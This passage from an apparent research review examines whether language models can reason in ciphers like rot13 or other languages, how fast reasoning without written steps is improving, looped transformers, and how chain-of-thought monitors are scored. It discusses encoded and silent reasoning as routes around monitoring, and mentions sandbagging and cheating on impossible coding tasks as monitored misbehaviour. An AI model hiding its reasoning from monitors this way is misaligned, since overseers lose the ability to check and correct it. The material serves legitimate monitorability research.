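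Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied many sources of text at once. They ran 774 training experiments on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and evaluated them in 48 languages. Leaving aside repeated text, their law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D_eff)^β, where D_eff = D_target + Σ τᵢ·Dᵢ

D_target is the amount of text in the target language, each Dᵢ is the amount in another language, and τᵢ is how much a token of that other language helps with learning the target language.

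The value of τ largely determines how much prevalence matters. Suppose a model trains on a billion tokens of rot13 and a trillion of English. If an English token is worth 0.01 of a rot13 token, English contributes 10 billion effective tokens, and doubling the rot13 data raises the total only from 11 billion to 12 billion. If an English token is worth 0.0001 of a rot13 token, English contributes 0.1 billion, and doubling the rot13 data nearly doubles the total. The evidence reviewed here contains no measurement of τ for any cipher.

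Indirect evidence is mixed on how much English training data helps with rot13. Longpre and colleagues found that languages sharing a script helped each other more, or interfered less, than languages with different scripts. They attribute this mainly to shared word fragments. Rot13 uses the same alphabet as English but breaks into different fragments, so it would miss much of this benefit. But it keeps English grammar, which no foreign language does.

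Adding languages also takes up capacity. Longpre and colleagues estimate that a model needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much data in total to handle four times as many languages just as well. That is 32% less data per language, because training on one language improves performance on others. An obscure cipher would presumably take up capacity too, but only a modest share of a large model's.

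### From prediction to reasoning

All these laws describe loss, and Hernandez and colleagues note that their results may not carry over to supervised or reinforcement learning. Accuracy also doesn't depend on loss alone. A model can reach parity in an encoding that it still predicts worse than English, especially if it writes longer chains of thought, as o1 did for rot12. A model might also learn to predict enciphered spellings quite well and still fail at every problem that takes several steps. The models in *EsoLang-Bench* solved none of the problems above the easiest of four levels, either with documentation alone or with three examples.

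Low training loss can even be a sign that a network has learned something that won't work on new examples. *ALICE* (2025) trained small, specialised networks to solve ciphers in which any letter can stand for any other. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ such ciphers, so a network can't memorise them all. Networks trained on 1,000 or fewer ciphers reached lower training loss than those trained on more, but did poorly on new ones. Networks trained on about 1,500 solved new ciphers almost perfectly.

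Training on a few thousand varied ciphers might therefore teach a general skill, making the prevalence of any one cipher matter much less. *ALICE* shows this only for decoding, in networks built for that purpose. The evidence reviewed here does not show whether a language model trained on many ciphers could then reason in a new one.

A short program can convert as much English as a developer wants into rot13 or base64. This can include worked solutions to hard problems, which would be better practice for encoded reasoning than the jokes and spoilers found online. Text in a rare human language such as Swahili is more limited, and repeating it brings diminishing returns. In Longpre and colleagues' formula, repeating U unique tokens never helps more than training on U × (1 + 1/λ) unique tokens, where λ measures how fast the benefit of repetition fades.

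Reinforcement learning could add to this by rewarding correct answers that a model reaches through encoded steps, but only if the model already produces such answers at least occasionally. If a model never writes legible rot13, developers would probably have to train it on converted examples first, as Fang and Marks did in about a day of training.

Developers currently have little commercial reason to train models on encoded text, so most encodings will probably stay rare in training data. But developers could easily do so, at least with simple ciphers. A forecast based on how much rot13 the web contains could be wrong within days if a developer decided to train on rot13.

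## How close does reasoning in other languages come to reasoning in English?

Natural languages are the best available guide to how well a model reasons when its steps aren't in English. Of the families of encodings in the evidence reviewed here, they span the widest range of prevalence in training text and have the longest record of reasoning tests. For example, PaLM, a 2022 Google model with 540 billion parameters, learned from text that was 78% English, 3.5% German and 0.005% Swahili.

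Many multilingual tests do not isolate how well a model reasons in another language. A model that fails a Swahili question may have misread it, or may have understood it and then reasoned badly in Swahili. A high score can also mislead, because the model may have read the question in Swahili but reasoned in English. *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer* (Bajpai and Chakraborty, 2025) found that two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters often switched to English partway through, even when the whole prompt was in another language. A useful test keeps the question the same and changes only the language of the written reasoning.

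### The first scores, from 2022

*Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) compared reasoning in English with reasoning in other languages using MGSM, 250 school-level word problems that professional translators put into ten languages. Each prompt began with a few worked examples that showed either the answer alone, reasoning in the language of the question, or reasoning in English, and the model followed the pattern. The results include all three scores needed to calculate normalised uplift, U, with English reasoning as the plain-text condition.

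| Model and question | Direct | Reasoning in own language | Reasoning in English | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, German | 18.8% | 49.2% | 53.6% | 0.87 |
| PaLM, Swahili | 15.6% | 35.2% | 44.4% | 0.68 |
| GPT-3, German | 14.8% | 36.0% | 44.0% | 0.73 |
| GPT-3, Swahili | 8.8% | 11.2% | 20.8% | 0.20 |

If the scores are independent samples, the standard error of U is 0.12 or 0.13 in the first three rows and 0.21 in the last. The difference between German and Swahili could therefore be due to chance for PaLM, but probably isn't for GPT-3.

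How common a language was in PaLM's training data predicted U poorly. Bengali was nearly as rare as Swahili, yet it had a U of 0.99. Japanese was about 60 times as common as Bengali and had a U of only 0.71. Smaller versions of PaLM had trained on the same amount of each language but solved few problems in any of them. Size itself therefore improved multilingual reasoning, though this doesn't show that the gap with English reasoning narrowed.

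### Reading the question and reasoning about it

*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) separated the two sources of difficulty by combining 11 question languages with 11 reasoning languages. It used s1, a family of models made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on 1,000 examples of English reasoning. To make the model reason in a particular language, the experimenters translated the instructions into that language and started the model's reasoning with a translated phrase such as "Okay, let me try to figure this out". The table shows some of the MGSM scores for the 14-billion-parameter version.

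| Question | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in French | Reasoning in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.4% | 94.8% | 84.0% |
| French | 88.4% | 88.0% | 72.8% |
| Swahili | 59.6% | 55.6% | 44.4% |

When the question and the reasoning were both in Swahili, switching only the reasoning to English raised the score by 15 points, and switching only the question to English raised it by 40. Most of the model's trouble with Swahili was therefore in understanding the question.

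The top row is the closest match to a cipher test, because the question in a cipher test would normally stay in English. In that row, reasoning in Swahili lowered accuracy by 10 points compared with English, and reasoning in French did not lower it. Reasoning in Chinese scored 96.8%, but that is only six more correct answers out of 250 than English.

Reasoning in Swahili took about 3.5 times as much computation as reasoning in French on the same problems. Across languages, longer chains of thought were associated with lower accuracy.

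### Larger models and harder problems

*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* compared three sizes of s1 on MGSM and found that larger models lose less accuracy when they reason in the language of the question. The paper grouped English, German, Spanish, French, Russian, Japanese and Chinese as common languages, and Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai as rarer ones.

| Parameters | Common, English reasoning | Common, own language | Rarer, English reasoning | Rarer, own language |
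|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 86.9% | 84.5% | 53.6% | 44.4% |
| 14 billion | 90.3% | 89.0% | 73.9% | 65.4% |
| 32 billion | 91.2% | 90.5% | 80.8% | 73.4% |

The average loss fell from 2.4 points to 0.7 in the common languages. Both figures include English, where the loss is zero by design, so the averages for the other six languages are about a sixth higher.

In the rarer languages, the gap narrowed from 9.2 points at 7 billion parameters to 7.4 at 32 billion, but it widened when measured as a ratio of errors. Reasoning in the question's own language produced 1.2 times as many errors as English reasoning at the smaller size and 1.4 times as many at the larger.

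Reasoning in other languages falls much further short of English on harder problems. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested open models on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. The models were distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained on reasoning that R1 generated. Forcing the 32-billion-parameter model to reason in a specified language cut its AIME score from 25.5% to 17.0%, but left its score on the easier MGSM problems about the same (70.2% before, 71.7% after). The 7-billion-parameter model lost about half its AIME score, compared with a third for the larger model.

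*Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) found a far larger loss in the same family of models. On AIME problems in nine languages, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 28.8 points lower on average when it reasoned in the question's language instead of English. In all nine languages, it scored no higher than the 7-billion-parameter model did working entirely in English. Scores in Marathi, Telugu and Swahili stayed near zero at every model size.

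The two results differ partly because their baselines differ. Even when it wasn't forced to, Qi and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model reasoned in the requested language on 46% of AIME problems, so their baseline already included a lot of non-English reasoning. Barua and colleagues' baseline was reasoning entirely in English. They also marked an answer wrong if less than 90% of the reasoning was in the required language, so their scores reflect failures to use that language as well as failures to reason correctly.

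Even larger models did not close the gap. Barua and colleagues measured a loss of 28.4 points for a 70-billion-parameter model and 40.8 points for a 49-billion-parameter model. The 70-billion-parameter model often switched to Chinese when it was supposed to reason in Japanese, but most of its answers after switching were also wrong.

On MMLU-ProX, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the gap was much smaller than on AIME, and at 32 billion parameters reasoning in Chinese and French scored higher than reasoning in English. Barua and colleagues think chain length explains the difference, since AIME chains were two to four times as long. That fits the idea that errors accumulate over a long chain. But knowledge questions also depend less on written steps, so bad reasoning would reduce accuracy less there even if the chains were equally long.

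The kinds of mistake changed too. In a sample of the 70-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, output failures such as endless repetition rose from 0.7% of errors with English reasoning to 11.3% with reasoning in the question's language, while faulty reasoning steps fell from 47.6% to 34.4%. This is some evidence that writing in the language is a separate difficulty from working out the next step. But the model gave many more wrong answers overall, so it may have made just as many reasoning mistakes as it did in English.

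### What targeted training changes

Most of the models in these tests learned to reason at length mainly from English examples, but a small amount of training in the target language can make a large difference. Barua and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 English chains of thought, and other copies on translations of those chains, with one language per copy. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems easier than AIME, average accuracy when reasoning in the nine languages was 33.4% after the English training and 78.3% after the translated training. On AIME, accuracy was 12.8 points higher after the translated training.

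Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, used far more data. For each of five languages, they trained two copies of the same base model on about 10 billion tokens per copy. Both copies had the same training questions and answers in that language, but the reasoning was in that language for one copy and in English for the other.

Neither study reports a direct-answer score, so only an upper limit on U can be calculated. When encoded reasoning scores below plain text, U falls as the direct score rises, so U is highest when the direct score is zero. It then equals the encoded score divided by the plain-text score. The table shows this limit for AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

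| Question and training | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in own language | Highest possible U |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, 20,000 English chains | 45.7% | 31.0% | 0.68 |
| French, 10 billion tokens | 62.8% | 55.7% | 0.89 |
| Chinese, 20,000 English chains | 43.0% | 24.3% | 0.57 |
| Chinese, 10 billion tokens | 59.1% | 53.9% | 0.91 |
| Swahili, 20,000 English chains | 24.7% | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| Swahili, 10 billion tokens | 59.7% | 47.7% | 0.80 |

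The rows with 20,000 English chains come from Barua and colleagues, and the others come from Lasbordes and colleagues. The two studies used different translations and scoring rules, but those differences could hardly explain the change in Swahili. The model has the same number of parameters in every row, so the improvement came from training.

Outside competition mathematics, the remaining gaps were small. Reasoning in the question's language scored between 1.9 points (Spanish) and 3.5 points (Swahili) below reasoning in English, averaged over five benchmarks. Coding scores were almost equal. On the Swahili version of MGSM, reasoning in Swahili scored higher than reasoning in English, at 93.2% against 89.7%.

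Lasbordes and colleagues also varied the amount of training data from 100 million to 10 billion tokens. As the data increased, Swahili went from 18 points behind English to 7, which brought it close to the more common languages. French, German, Spanish and Chinese stayed 4.5 to 6 points behind English, even as all the scores rose. Each model answered questions in its own language, so these gaps include any trouble it had reading the questions.

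Lasbordes and colleagues copied the middle layers of the English-trained model into each of the models trained in other languages, which continued to reason in their own languages. This closed the entire average gap with English reasoning for Spanish, 83% to 89% of it for French and German, 60% for Swahili and 27% for Chinese. The result fits the evidence that languages share concepts in the middle layers. However, the comparison favors the combined models, because each benefited from two training runs and the English-reasoning model from only one.

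*Building Multilingual Bridges* (Mofakhami, Sahu et al., 2026) trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model to reason in 45 languages and a matching model that always reasoned in English. In languages other than English, the multilingual model scored at most 2 to 3 points lower than the English-reasoning model on five of six benchmarks. On PolyMath, a harder mathematics test, it scored 11.1% against 18.6%, so U is at most 0.60. The other gaps are small partly because of the choice of tests. One benchmark offers two options per question, so guessing gets half of them right, and two others test instruction following and open-ended writing.

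Their experiments also suggest that training a model to reason in some languages can lead it to reason in others. The model reasoned in an untrained language on 14% of MGSM problems when its training included reasoning in one language besides English, 35% with two, and 60% with ten. Accuracy hardly changed. Training on several ciphers might also encourage reasoning in others, although the model already knew the untrained languages from ordinary text.

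A model's earlier knowledge of a language seems to matter a great deal. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, used reinforcement learning to reward Japanese reasoning in two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and a version of it that had already trained on a large amount of extra Japanese text. The second model reasoned in Japanese every time after a few hundred steps, while Qwen3-8B did so only 3% of the time after 15,000. The second model was competitive with English reasoning on most English-language benchmarks but fell behind on science and mathematics questions in Japanese. Jinnai suspects this is because its reasoning training included too few Japanese questions.

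The wording of the training examples has a less consistent effect. In *Isolating the Language Shell*, Kwon, Jang and colleagues (2026) wrote the same correct solutions in English, in translation, and in English with key terms translated. They trained two 4-billion-parameter models on each version and tested them in Korean, Chinese and German at two levels of difficulty. Translated reasoning beat English reasoning in 4 of the 12 comparisons. The only clear differences were in the Qwen model, and all of them favored English.

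Perplexity predicted these results poorly. For Korean, the mixed version had the highest perplexity under the Qwen model, at 2.55 compared with 2.08 for English. Yet after training on the mixed version, the model solved 40.8% of the harder problems, compared with 35.2% after training on English and 25.6% after training on translated reasoning. The model trained on the mixed version wrote almost entirely in English on those problems, so its score is not evidence for reasoning in Korean.

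### Has any language reached parity?

Several common languages are within 5 points of English on school-level mathematics and coding. On competition mathematics, the gap was more than 5 points for every language that Lasbordes and colleagues tested, though it was only 5.2 points for Spanish and Chinese.

The best case for parity on hard problems comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*. They tested Qwen3-4B at several stages of training, using 70 competition problems in Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian. The released model got 76.2% right, but it reasoned almost entirely in English when the question was in Spanish, French or Arabic. After training on 43,218 chains of thought in six languages, it reasoned in the question's language 99.4% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 61.4%.

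Li and colleagues then continued training with reinforcement learning in two separate runs. The first rewarded only correct answers, and the model reverted to English, reasoning in the question's language 8.7% of the time. The second also rewarded reasoning in the question's language, but in its final phase it gave that reward only when the answer was correct. In that run, the model reasoned in the question's language 99.8% of the time. Accuracy was 60.5% in the first run and 60.1% in the second.

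The two models scored within 0.4 points of each other, but both scored about 16 points below the model Alibaba had released. Reasoning in other languages probably didn't cause most of that drop, since training on English chains alone lowered English accuracy by a similar amount. The result therefore shows that reasoning in these languages can match English reasoning in a weakened model, but not that it can match the best English reasoning the same model once produced. The comparison also used only one run of each kind, and with 70 problems it could miss a real difference of several points.

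None of these tests covers the current leading models. *PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, in 18 languages. Its main scores don't show how well the models reason in each language, because the models could choose which language to reason in. When Wang and colleagues controlled the language, reasoning in English usually improved performance and reasoning in the language of the question usually reduced it. Those models are now more than a year old, and the evidence reviewed here includes no tests of their successors that control the reasoning language.

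### Why a language is not a cipher

A common language has its own tokens in a model's vocabulary. Li and colleagues found that the same text took 1.3 times as many tokens in Russian as in English, and almost the same number in Chinese. A Caesar cipher takes about 2.5 times as many with GPT-4's tokenizer. Chains of thought in French or Chinese therefore have less extra length in which errors can occur than chains of thought in a cipher.

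Natural languages also have textbooks, proofs and arguments originally written in them. A model can learn how people reason in French from such texts, but the web has few of them in rot13.

Finally, languages have human readers, which gives developers a reason to improve how models reason in them. Users want to follow a model's reasoning in their own language, so Cohere, which sells language models, trained one to reason in 45 languages. Native speakers can also catch mistakes. Language experts working on PolyMath found content errors in up to 20% of the harder Swahili problems that GPT-4o had translated. Converting text into a cipher mechanically avoids such errors.

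Without targeted training, reasoning in a rare cipher is more likely to resemble reasoning in Swahili than in French. The 8-billion-parameter model that learned to reason only from English examples understood enough Swahili to solve a quarter of the AIME problems when it reasoned in English, but it solved almost none when it had to reason in Swahili.

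## How fast is reasoning without written steps improving?

Normalised uplift measures encoded reasoning relative to the model's direct-answer score, which is rising. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.5 gets 39% right with no written steps, so written reasoning of any kind can add at most 61 points. GPT-6 Astra gets 77%, which leaves at most 23. Putting the numbers 1 to 500 in the prompt as filler raises Astra's score by 12 points, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, so the content of a rot13 chain could add at most about 11 points more than the filler does.

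At the limit, a model that needs no written steps would reach parity on that test whatever its skill with the encoding.

### Three minutes, doubling every year

Redwood Research measures this ability by a model's no-CoT time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that the model solves half the time without written steps. The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, software tool use and safety-related questions. Prompts and restrictions on the output format stopped the models from reasoning in writing before they answered.

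The researchers assigned each question a human time, which is the average time a person would take to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Some benchmarks came with measured times, and the researchers ran small trials for others. For the rest, they used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7, prompted with examples of real human times.

They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. One way to write the curve is

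P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where P(t) is the chance of solving a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If s is 0.55, a model with a 3-minute horizon solves about 77% of 20-second tasks and 22% of 30-minute tasks, so the horizon is not a sharp limit.

GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes. Since 2019 the horizon has doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. Extending the median trend gives about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

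The level is even less certain than the growth rate. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 0.84 to 62 minutes because the result depends heavily on which benchmarks are averaged. The growth rate changed little when the researchers dropped any single model or kept only questions with measured human times. Separate fits for each subject gave doubling times of 246 to 387 days.

As a check on the human times, Redwood Research also measured each question's difficulty in tokens of written reasoning, using the shortest successful attempt out of eight by o3-mini, an older reasoning model. GPT-5.5 can answer questions without written reasoning that take o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and this figure has doubled every 437 days (341 to 571). If the trend continues, it would reach about 3,700 tokens by 2028 and 12,000 by 2030. The interval is narrower than the one for human times partly because the researchers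 treated the token counts as exact, but the similar doubling times suggest that the trend does not come from the estimates of human times.

Some of the growth may come from better memory, since the benchmarks include factual questions that a model can answer by recall. The results may also understate growth, because reasoning models may do unusually badly when forced to answer immediately, which they are seldom trained to do.

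Progress has been about twice as fast with written steps. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found that the length of software tasks models can complete with a chain of thought doubled every 182 days. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and Redwood Research attributes most of the later progress to written reasoning. A growing range of tasks is therefore too long for a direct answer but short enough for plain-text reasoning. Testers of encoded reasoning should still be able to find suitable tasks if they keep moving to harder ones.

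A fixed set of tasks will not stay suitable as models get better at answering directly. With s at 0.55, a model with a 3-minute horizon directly solves 34% of problems that take humans 10 minutes, and one with a 30-minute horizon solves 65%. If plain-text reasoning scores 90% in both cases, the possible gain from encoded reasoning falls from 56 percentage points to 25.

### GPT-6 Astra's jump

GPT-6 Astra arrived in September 2026, about five months after the newest model in Redwood Research's data. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that its time horizon without written steps is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. Redwood Research's median trend would have reached 15 minutes in early 2029 and 40 minutes in the second half of 2030. Even at the fastest growth rate in the trend's 95% interval, a 3-minute horizon would have grown to only a little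 over 5 minutes by September 2026.

The scores on individual benchmarks show what changed:

| Task, answered directly | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chained look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Linguistics Olympiad problems | 31% | 52% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
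| Encoding hidden messages | 74% | 75% |

Astra's score rose by an average of 19.5 points across 37 benchmarks and fell on only four. Many of the largest gains were on tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Astra made no mistakes on the look-up test, even with ten look-ups in a row, although a model with a fixed number of layers should struggle with this kind of problem if it cannot write anything down.

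The last row is more directly relevant to encoded reasoning. Astra became far better at reasoning without written steps but hardly better at encoding messages, so improving at one does not automatically improve the other. The comparison is loose because the task was to hide a message, not to reason in a cipher.

The improvement is clear, but it is hard to convert into minutes because Astra fails too few of the test's tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. A curve fitted to the real short-answer tasks gives a horizon of 150 minutes, with a slope s of only 0.28. On that curve, Astra would solve a third of tasks that take a person 32 hours, which is hard to believe of a model that solves 15% of KenKen number puzzles. Small errors also change the horizon a lot when the curve is this flat. An extra five percentage points of success near 50% would double it.

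To get a more plausible fit, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This cut the estimate from 150 minutes to about 19. One commenter objected that the data did not support this assumption, since it changed what the fitted curve predicted. The researchers replied that the original curve was not very informative either, and that the median stayed between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours when they varied the number and length of the imaginary tasks. This is a reasonable defence of a rough range, but the 19-minute figure results largely from the assumption.

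Removing the saturated benchmarks instead gives about 9 minutes. This is probably too low, because removing them excludes the tasks on which Astra does best.

Astra also received a different prompt from the earlier models. The prompt told it to work in "immediate-recall mode" and give the answer as its first token, which helped elicit direct answers. Some of the jump could therefore come from the prompt, although the researcher who ran the test doubted that this affected the analysis. A prompt alone seems unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 55%.

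### The UK institute's estimate

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests leading models before release, has also found a jump. Its December 2026 technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, concludes that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

According to a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. An earlier estimate from the institute, also for mathematics alone, was 30 minutes.

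The institute's 40 minutes and GPT-5.5's 3 minutes on Redwood Research's curve measure different things, so they don't establish a thirteenfold rise. Redwood Research averages over many subjects, and Astra's horizon varies between them from about 15 seconds on KenKen to 2.6 hours on a test of spotting sabotage in another model's actions. On the competition mathematics in the same suite, Astra's horizon is about 24 minutes, with an interval of 17 to 41, so the institute's figure is near the top of that range.

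A strong competition student is also faster than the average person, so a problem that takes the student 40 minutes would count as a longer task on Redwood Research's scale. The news report gives no success rate for the 40-minute problems, whereas the horizon is defined at 50% success.

Comparing the institute's two figures with each other avoids most of these problems. A rise from 6 minutes to 40 is about 2.7 doublings, which would take 2.8 years at Redwood Research's rate. Both tests suggest that Astra is years ahead of the earlier trend. One model is not enough to tell whether growth has permanently sped up or jumped once.

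### Why better prediction may mean better direct answers

Part of the growth may follow from ordinary scaling. Perplexity turns a model's loss into a more intuitive number:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in a test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were choosing at random among eight tokens. The exponent is the average loss, so a scaling law for loss can also be used to forecast perplexity. Reducing the loss by 0.1 lowers perplexity by about 10%.

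Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that lower perplexity in the base model (the model before any training to follow instructions or reason at length) improves reasoning without written steps. Some changes to the architecture also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models instead increased CoT controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about its chain of thought.

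draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, brings together further evidence for the same relationship. The post, which appeared on the forum LessWrong on 5 December, reports a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and how well the finished model answers directly. It argues that every leading developer should publish its own figures, as OpenAI has done.

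A plausible reason for the link is that ordinary text often leaves out the working. A textbook may state a problem and then give the answer, and a model can predict that answer well only if it works it out in its layers or remembers it. Training a model to lower its loss on such text therefore partly trains it to answer without written steps.

However, correlation among finished models is weaker evidence than it looks. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger, newer and deeper, and more layers would allow more silent steps whatever the perplexity. Models from different companies are also hard to compare because their tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. A developer can separate these causes much more easily, since it can train models that differ in only one respect.

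Perplexity also misses a lot of progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how fast openly available reasoning models improve when their base models predict text equally well. Their scores on an index of general capability rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The usual explanation for this remaining improvement is better post-training. Ivanov measured general capability, not direct answers, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's.

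Together these findings suggest that better base models and better reasoning training affect encoded reasoning differently. Better base models raise the direct score, which reduces the gain from written steps, while better reasoning training mostly raises the plain-text score, which increases that gain. This is an inference, and the two effects probably overlap, because a base model with lower perplexity should also reason better in writing and may be better at predicting rare text such as rot13.

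### Looped transformers

Looping, also called recurrent depth, is the architectural change that has drawn the most attention. An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once. A looped transformer sends the activations from the last layer back to the first and runs the same layers several times before it outputs the next token. Some designs loop only the middle layers.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, define the effective depth as

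L_eff = L_fixed + T · L_loop

where L_fixed is the number of layers that run once, L_loop is the number that repeat, and T is how many times they run. Ouro-2.6B, an open model from the Chinese company ByteDance, has 48 layers and runs all of them four times, so its effective depth is 192. The loops add no parameters, but each one takes as much computation as the first pass.

Looping runs the same layers repeatedly, so a result that forms in a high layer can return to a lower one as activations, without the model writing anything. This partly removes the limit that makes written steps so useful. How much it helps depends on whether repeated layers work as well as separate ones. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, a 2025 Google paper described in 新智元's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), found that a model with k layers run L times came close to an ordinary model with k × L layers on many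 reasoning tasks.

More loops do not always make a model more capable. When Wang and colleagues ran the Ouro models for six or eight loops instead of the usual four, success rates on most tasks stayed about the same. The models could write out their reasoning in those tests, which may have hidden gains in reasoning without written steps.

Looping could make a model better at encoded reasoning while lowering its normalised uplift. Suppose a 48-layer model needs 15 layers to decode its earlier steps and 15 to encode the next one, which leaves 18 for the problem. With four loops it would have 192 layers and, if it converts the text only once, 162 left for the problem. Reasoning in rot13 should then become easier, but so should answering without written steps. If the direct score rose from 40% to 75%, the rot13 score rose from 60% to 80%, and the plain-text score stayed at 90%, normalised uplift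 would fall from 0.4 to 0.33.

### Is Astra looped?

The claim that Astra is a looped transformer rests on press reporting. According to Reece (2026), in *Astra*, the technology news site The Information reported it shortly before the model's release. In later writing, Wang and colleagues say people have "speculated" that Astra has this design, draganover says it "reportedly" does, and Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats it as a rumour. None of the sources reviewed here contains confirmation from OpenAI.

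Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to the report that the company's most advanced models, including Astra, have at most about twice the computational depth of GPT-4. This limits how much the models can loop but doesn't rule out looping. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, a 50-layer model that ran its layers four times would have an effective depth of 200 and fit his description.

If his figure is right, Astra's jump is hard to explain by depth alone. When each step of a problem takes one layer, doubling the depth only doubles the number of steps a model can do, but Astra's horizon is probably 5 to 13 times GPT-5.5's. The two ratios don't have to match, because the horizon is measured in human minutes rather than steps, and some networks can cover many more steps with a few extra layers by working on parts of the chain in parallel. Still, Astra probably also makes better use of its layers.

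Raschka likewise doubts that looping explains why newer models write less. He argues (in Chinese translation in 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*) that stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need fewer written steps. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and that nobody calls Sol less interpretable for using fewer. His argument explains shorter chains better than Astra's direct answers, because a model that writes no steps has no written mistakes to avoid.

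Pachocki wrote at the time that chain-of-thought monitoring was weakening "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". OpenAI's November study is consistent with this, since it lists both lower perplexity and architecture as causes. If perplexity matters most, direct answers will keep improving as developers scale up ordinary transformers, whether or not Astra has a loop.

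## What would encoded reasoning mean for monitoring model output?

A model that reasons in encoded text leaves written reasoning to check, unlike a model that answers without written steps, but the text is useful for monitoring only if the reader can understand it.

Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, outputs and actions. The observer, called a monitor, is usually another language model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies among the things monitoring can detect.

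A monitor may see a model's chain of thought, its actions (including final answers and commands sent to other software), or both. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on that model, concludes that actions alone would reveal many kinds of highly destructive behaviour. Actions are less useful for detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), because a model that fails on purpose may produce the same work as one that tried and failed.

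In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues compared monitors that saw different parts of a model's output. They treat monitorability as dependent on the monitor as well as the model. If a model reasons honestly in French and the monitor can't read French, it can't oversee the model, even though the text contains everything it needs.

### Scoring a monitor

To score a monitor, a tester has to know what the model did. Guan and colleagues built 13 evaluations around situations where the tester can know this. In some, they gave the model a hint in certain runs, and the monitor had to detect whether the hint had influenced the answer. Others used problems that the model could solve only by using one of a few theorems, and the monitor had to find one of those theorems in the reasoning. Another kind gave the model a coding task that was impossible to complete honestly,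 so the model must have cheated if its code passed the tests.

Their metric is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of harmless runs that it does not flag. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 runs, and the monitor flags 80 of those along with 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Then g-mean², the product of the two rates, is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Flagging runs by coin flip would give 0.25. A monitor that never flagged a run would classify 90% of the runs correctly, but its g-mean² would be 0.

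The metric also doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves, which matters when comparing models. F1, a common alternative, combines the share of misbehaviour caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A monitor with a TPR and TNR of 0.99 has an F1 of 0.99 if half the runs are bad, but only 0.66 if 1% are. F1 can therefore make a model seem harder to monitor because it misbehaves less often.

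Monitors given only the chain of thought did much better than monitors given only actions, and those given everything generally did best. Longer chains were usually easier to monitor. One exception was a test of whether a model's reasoning shows that it is trying to please the user, where OpenAI found very low monitorability.

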